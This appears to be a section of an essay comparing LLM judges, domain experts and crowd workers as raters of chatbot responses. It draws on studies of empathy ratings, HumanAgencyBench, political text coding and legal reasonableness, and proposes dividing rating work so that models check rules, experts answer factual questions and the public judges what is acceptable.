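Agreement with another rater is evidence of validity only if that rater is a good guide to what the project is measuring. Suppose a lawyer and a worker both rate the list of laws that the chatbot gave the mobile game owner. The lawyer's rating is a reliable guide to whether the list is complete, so a worker who disagrees about that is probably wrong. But the lawyer's opinion has no special authority if the question is whether the worker would accept such an answer from a chatbot.

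### Judging whether a reply is supportive

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models rated the supporter's messages on 21 components, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

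| Ratings compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| The experts' median and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model | 0.60 |
| The experts' median and the crowd | 0.33 |

The crowd also gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One of four workers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that workers give the supporter credit for good intentions, whereas experts judge the words. Neither an hour of training nor averaging several workers' ratings made the crowd as reliable as the experts.

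For one set of conversations, however, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Raters estimated, for example, how far a reply would make that person feel understood. On six of the nine components, the crowd matched the person's own ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The experts agreed fairly well with each other about who would feel understood (kappas of 0.51 to 0.62), so their ratings were reliable, but they weren't a good measure of what the person reported feeling.

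Kumar and colleagues warn that workers and support-seekers may both have rated replies too generously. Weighted kappa is lower when groups differ in strictness, so two generous groups can agree better than a generous group and a strict one, even if neither generous group can tell which replies helped. Subtracting each group's average rating before comparing the groups would show how much this affects agreement. But generous ratings can be accurate if people feel better after a clumsy reply than experts expect, in which case workers who rate it highly predict its effect better than the experts do.

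### Why matching an average is easier

Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench to test whether chatbots help users stay in control of their own decisions. It tests six behaviours, including asking a clarifying question when a request leaves out crucial information. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each score at ten points and deducts points according to a rubric. To check these scores, the researchers had 468 workers rate 900 responses, with about five workers per response. The workers used materials as similar as possible to the judge's.

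o3's scores had an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' average, while each worker's scores had an average alpha of only 0.320 with the mean of the other workers. Much of this difference could come from averaging rather than from better judgment by o3. Averaging removes much of the noise in workers' ratings, so a consistent rater can match their average more closely than another worker can.

The size of this effect follows from the reliability formula for averages. If two sources of ratings have reliabilities $r_a$ and $r_b$, make independent errors and are equally strict overall, the expected alpha between them is

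$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1/r_a + 1/r_b}$$

A reliability of about 0.225 for a single worker would produce the 0.320 that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The next table shows what else that reliability would imply.

| Ratings compared | Expected alpha |
|---|---|
| One worker and another | 0.23 |
| One worker and the average of four others | 0.32 |
| A judge who always gives the public's exact average, and one worker | 0.37 |
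| The average of five workers and the average of five others | 0.59 |
| A judge who always gives the public's exact average, and the average of five workers | 0.74 |

By this rough estimate, o3 matched the crowd's average about as well as a second group of five workers would have. That makes o3 useful, since one call to a model costs less than five workers, but it doesn't show that o3 rates better than the crowd. A fair test would compare the model with the average rating from as many workers as the project would otherwise hire.

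*BabelSafe* (2026), a collection of safety tests in many languages, shows the same effect without any modelling. Ten people judged whether each AI response broke a stated safety rule. The same set of labels from a language model matched these people's individual answers 72.6% of the time and their majority answer 82.7% of the time.

The comparison in the empathy study also favours the model slightly, because Gemini's 0.60 is its agreement with the median of three experts, while the experts' 0.58 is their agreement with one another as individuals. The crowd's 0.33 is also agreement with the median, so this advantage can't explain why the crowd did so much worse than Gemini.

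Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. But they had written the rubric, so they may have preferred o3 because it followed the rubric more closely. They don't treat workers as a source of truth and recommend recruiting experts, such as teachers to judge whether a chatbot encourages learning. The four language models they tried as judges agreed with each other much more than people did, with alphas from 0.718 to 0.797. But models trained on similar data can share mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right.

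### Coding political texts

Workers also did worse than models in a study that compared raters with individual people rather than with an average. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-coding tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a passage is about fiscal policy. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written rules. Workers coded 20 texts per paper, 10 on which the models had agreed most and 10 on which they had agreed least.

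On these texts, the models agreed with the three authors more than the workers did (average alpha 0.329 versus 0.199). The models were closer to the authors in 11 of the 14 papers. But the authors had drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, so the authors and the models may have shared an understanding of the rules that the workers lacked.

For two of the papers, five subject experts coded the same texts. The table shows how often other raters gave the same label as an expert.

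| | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

Workers matched the experts more often than the models did on the disputed texts, but the way the researchers chose the texts explains much of this result. If half of the models label a text "yes" and half label it "no", half of them must disagree with any given expert, so the models were almost certain to match the experts about 50% of the time. For this reason, and because the table covers only 20 disputed texts, the result is weak evidence that people should handle the hard items.

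Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. The new rules helped the authors, the workers and all but some of the weaker models. The authors' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and the workers' alpha with one another rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Some of what looks like poor judgement by workers can therefore be the result of poor instructions.

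In all these tasks, workers applied a researcher's definition to a text rather than saying whether they approved of it, so the study can't show how well a model would replace workers who judge AI responses by their own values.

### A model can match the average and miss the spread

Suppose 60% of the public would accept each of 100 responses. A model that accepts all 100 agrees with the majority every time and with individual workers 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen workers agree with each other only 52% of the time. The model therefore scores higher on agreement than the typical worker, although its ratings don't reflect the views of the 40% who object.

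*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that ratings by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, explained 89% of the variation in people's average judgements of how appropriate behaviour was in 555 scenarios. This is a close match, but it concerns only averages, so it can't show whether the model would distinguish behaviour that most people rate as moderately appropriate from behaviour they disagree about.

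In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) looked at the spread of answers as well as the average. They asked 500 people and 26 language models 25 questions for which the law may require something "reasonable", such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, and the rest gave an ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times.

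The models' typical answers were often close to those of people who gave a reasonable amount, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models varied less. On the landlord notice question, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. The researchers point out that the models treated a flexible standard like a fixed rule. In the table below, the spread is the median distance between an answer and its group's median.

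| Reasonable amount | People: median | People: spread | Models: median | Models: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5 points | 5% | 2 points |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal from the country | 10 days | 8 days | 90 days | 60 days |

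The last row is an exception to the general pattern because the models varied far more than people did. It also makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that no typical model answer was wildly different from people's.

On several questions, the models' answers favoured governments and companies more than people's did. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. For example, the average similarity to the models was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for others, where 1 means the same pattern of answers. Patel and colleagues consider both findings preliminary.

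The study asked each model for its own answer, not for a prediction of how people's answers would vary. A model might do better at predicting that variation. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict disagreement had some success, though not enough to replace a count of real opinions. Even so, a project can't ask one model the same question 100 times and treat the answers as a survey of 100 people.

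### Which questions belong to experts and which to the public

Studies that score workers against experts often treat the experts' view as the standard. Whether they should depends on the question, and a project might ask several questions about the specific answer to the mobile game owner.

| Question | Best source |
|---|---|
| Does the children's privacy law apply to this company? | Lawyers |
| Does the owner's message mention the sale of user data? | Anyone who reads it carefully, including a language model |
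| Did the owner find the answer useful? | The owner |
| Do owners who read such an answer go on to call a lawyer? | A study of what owners do |
| Should a chatbot give this kind of answer to the public? | The public, with the facts in front of them |

A law doesn't apply just because many crowd workers think it does. The experts in Cheong's workshops knew more than the public about the risks of bad advice, but deciding how much risk to accept also required a value judgement. In that judgement, a lawyer who objects to chatbots that give legal information has no special authority over people who would rather have an imperfect answer than none. Lawyers may also have a professional interest in how often chatbots refer people to lawyers.

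If workers accept the specific answer only because they think its list of laws is complete, their approval shouldn't settle whether it is acceptable. This is a reason to correct the misunderstanding rather than replace the public with experts. A project can have lawyers check the answer first, tell workers which law is missing, and then ask whether the answer is acceptable. Those ratings would show what people think once they know about the error, which may differ from how users react when nobody warns them.

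The judgement task's question about harm to others combines a factual judgement with a value judgement. Experts can estimate how often readers will act on a wrong answer and how much it will harm them. The public should decide whether that harm outweighs the benefit to everyone else. If the form asks for a single number, a disagreement between workers and experts could be about either the amount of harm or whether the benefit justifies it.

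### Should LLM judges replace workers?

There are strong practical reasons to replace workers with models. A model can apply a long rubric to thousands of responses without fatigue and at much lower cost. The scores in HumanAgencyBench hardly changed when the researchers reworded the rubric's introduction or reordered its deductions, with alphas of about 0.90 or higher between versions. In the empathy and political science studies, models also agreed more closely than workers did with people who had relevant training. Some workers covertly use chatbots, so a project that pays for human ratings may be getting a model's ratings anyway.

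The accuracy of LLM judges varies a lot by subject. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that their safety judgements matched those of human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, but less than 60% of the time on responses about self-harm. Superficial features of a response also affected their judgements, in tests that included making responses wordier without changing their meaning. Newer judges may do better, but a project should test them on its own subject before relying on them.

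LLM judges also do worse where people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation with a chatbot. All five agreed on only about 25% of the items, and the judge's performance closely tracked their level of agreement. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because a narrow majority is a less stable target than a unanimous one. But a model that answers divisive cases confidently still hides the disagreement.

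The strongest reason to keep crowd workers is that ratings sometimes serve to show that the public accepts a chatbot's behaviour. Predicting the public's view can't replace asking people, however accurate the prediction, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't remove the need for a vote. People can also change their minds, and a model trained on older text may keep predicting what they used to think.

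This argument doesn't apply to every crowd task. Workers who check whether a response follows a written rubric have no say over what the rubric contains. If a model can do this checking more accurately, the project loses little by using it and can spend the money saved on questions that only people can answer.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using language models to check facts and apply written rules, experts to answer questions that need their knowledge, and crowd workers to judge what is acceptable. No project can afford a large crowd for every response, so each must also make the harder decision of which acceptability judgements need many workers.

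Disagreement between models is a useful sign that people may disagree too. In the political science tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three authors agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree. But even when the authors disagreed, two models usually gave the same label, so this method alone would miss many disputed texts.

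A single model's answers can also signal a likely mistake if they change when the prompt is reworded. In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to label each text using differently worded prompts, including a multiple-choice question and a leading one. If the answers varied, a person labelled the text instead. Programs trained on the resulting labels performed up to 21% better than programs trained on labels from a random division of the work between people and ChatGPT. The model's stated confidence was a less reliable guide. On one set of sentence pairs, its more confident answers matched the human labels less often. The tasks all had accepted answers, so the results show that unstable answers can reveal a model's mistakes, but not that they reveal disagreements over values.

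Neither disagreement between models nor variation within one model's answers would have flagged the landlord question for human review, because almost every model answered 24 hours. People's answers varied more. A project therefore also needs to send workers a random sample of the cases that look easy.

Suppose several models judge 1,000 responses and disagree on 200. Workers judge those 200 and a random 80 of the other 800. If workers are divided on 8 of the 80, the project should expect them to be divided on about 80 of the 800 responses on which the models agreed, though the true number could plausibly be from 40 to 150. That would be a good reason to send workers more of these responses before storing any of them as precedents.
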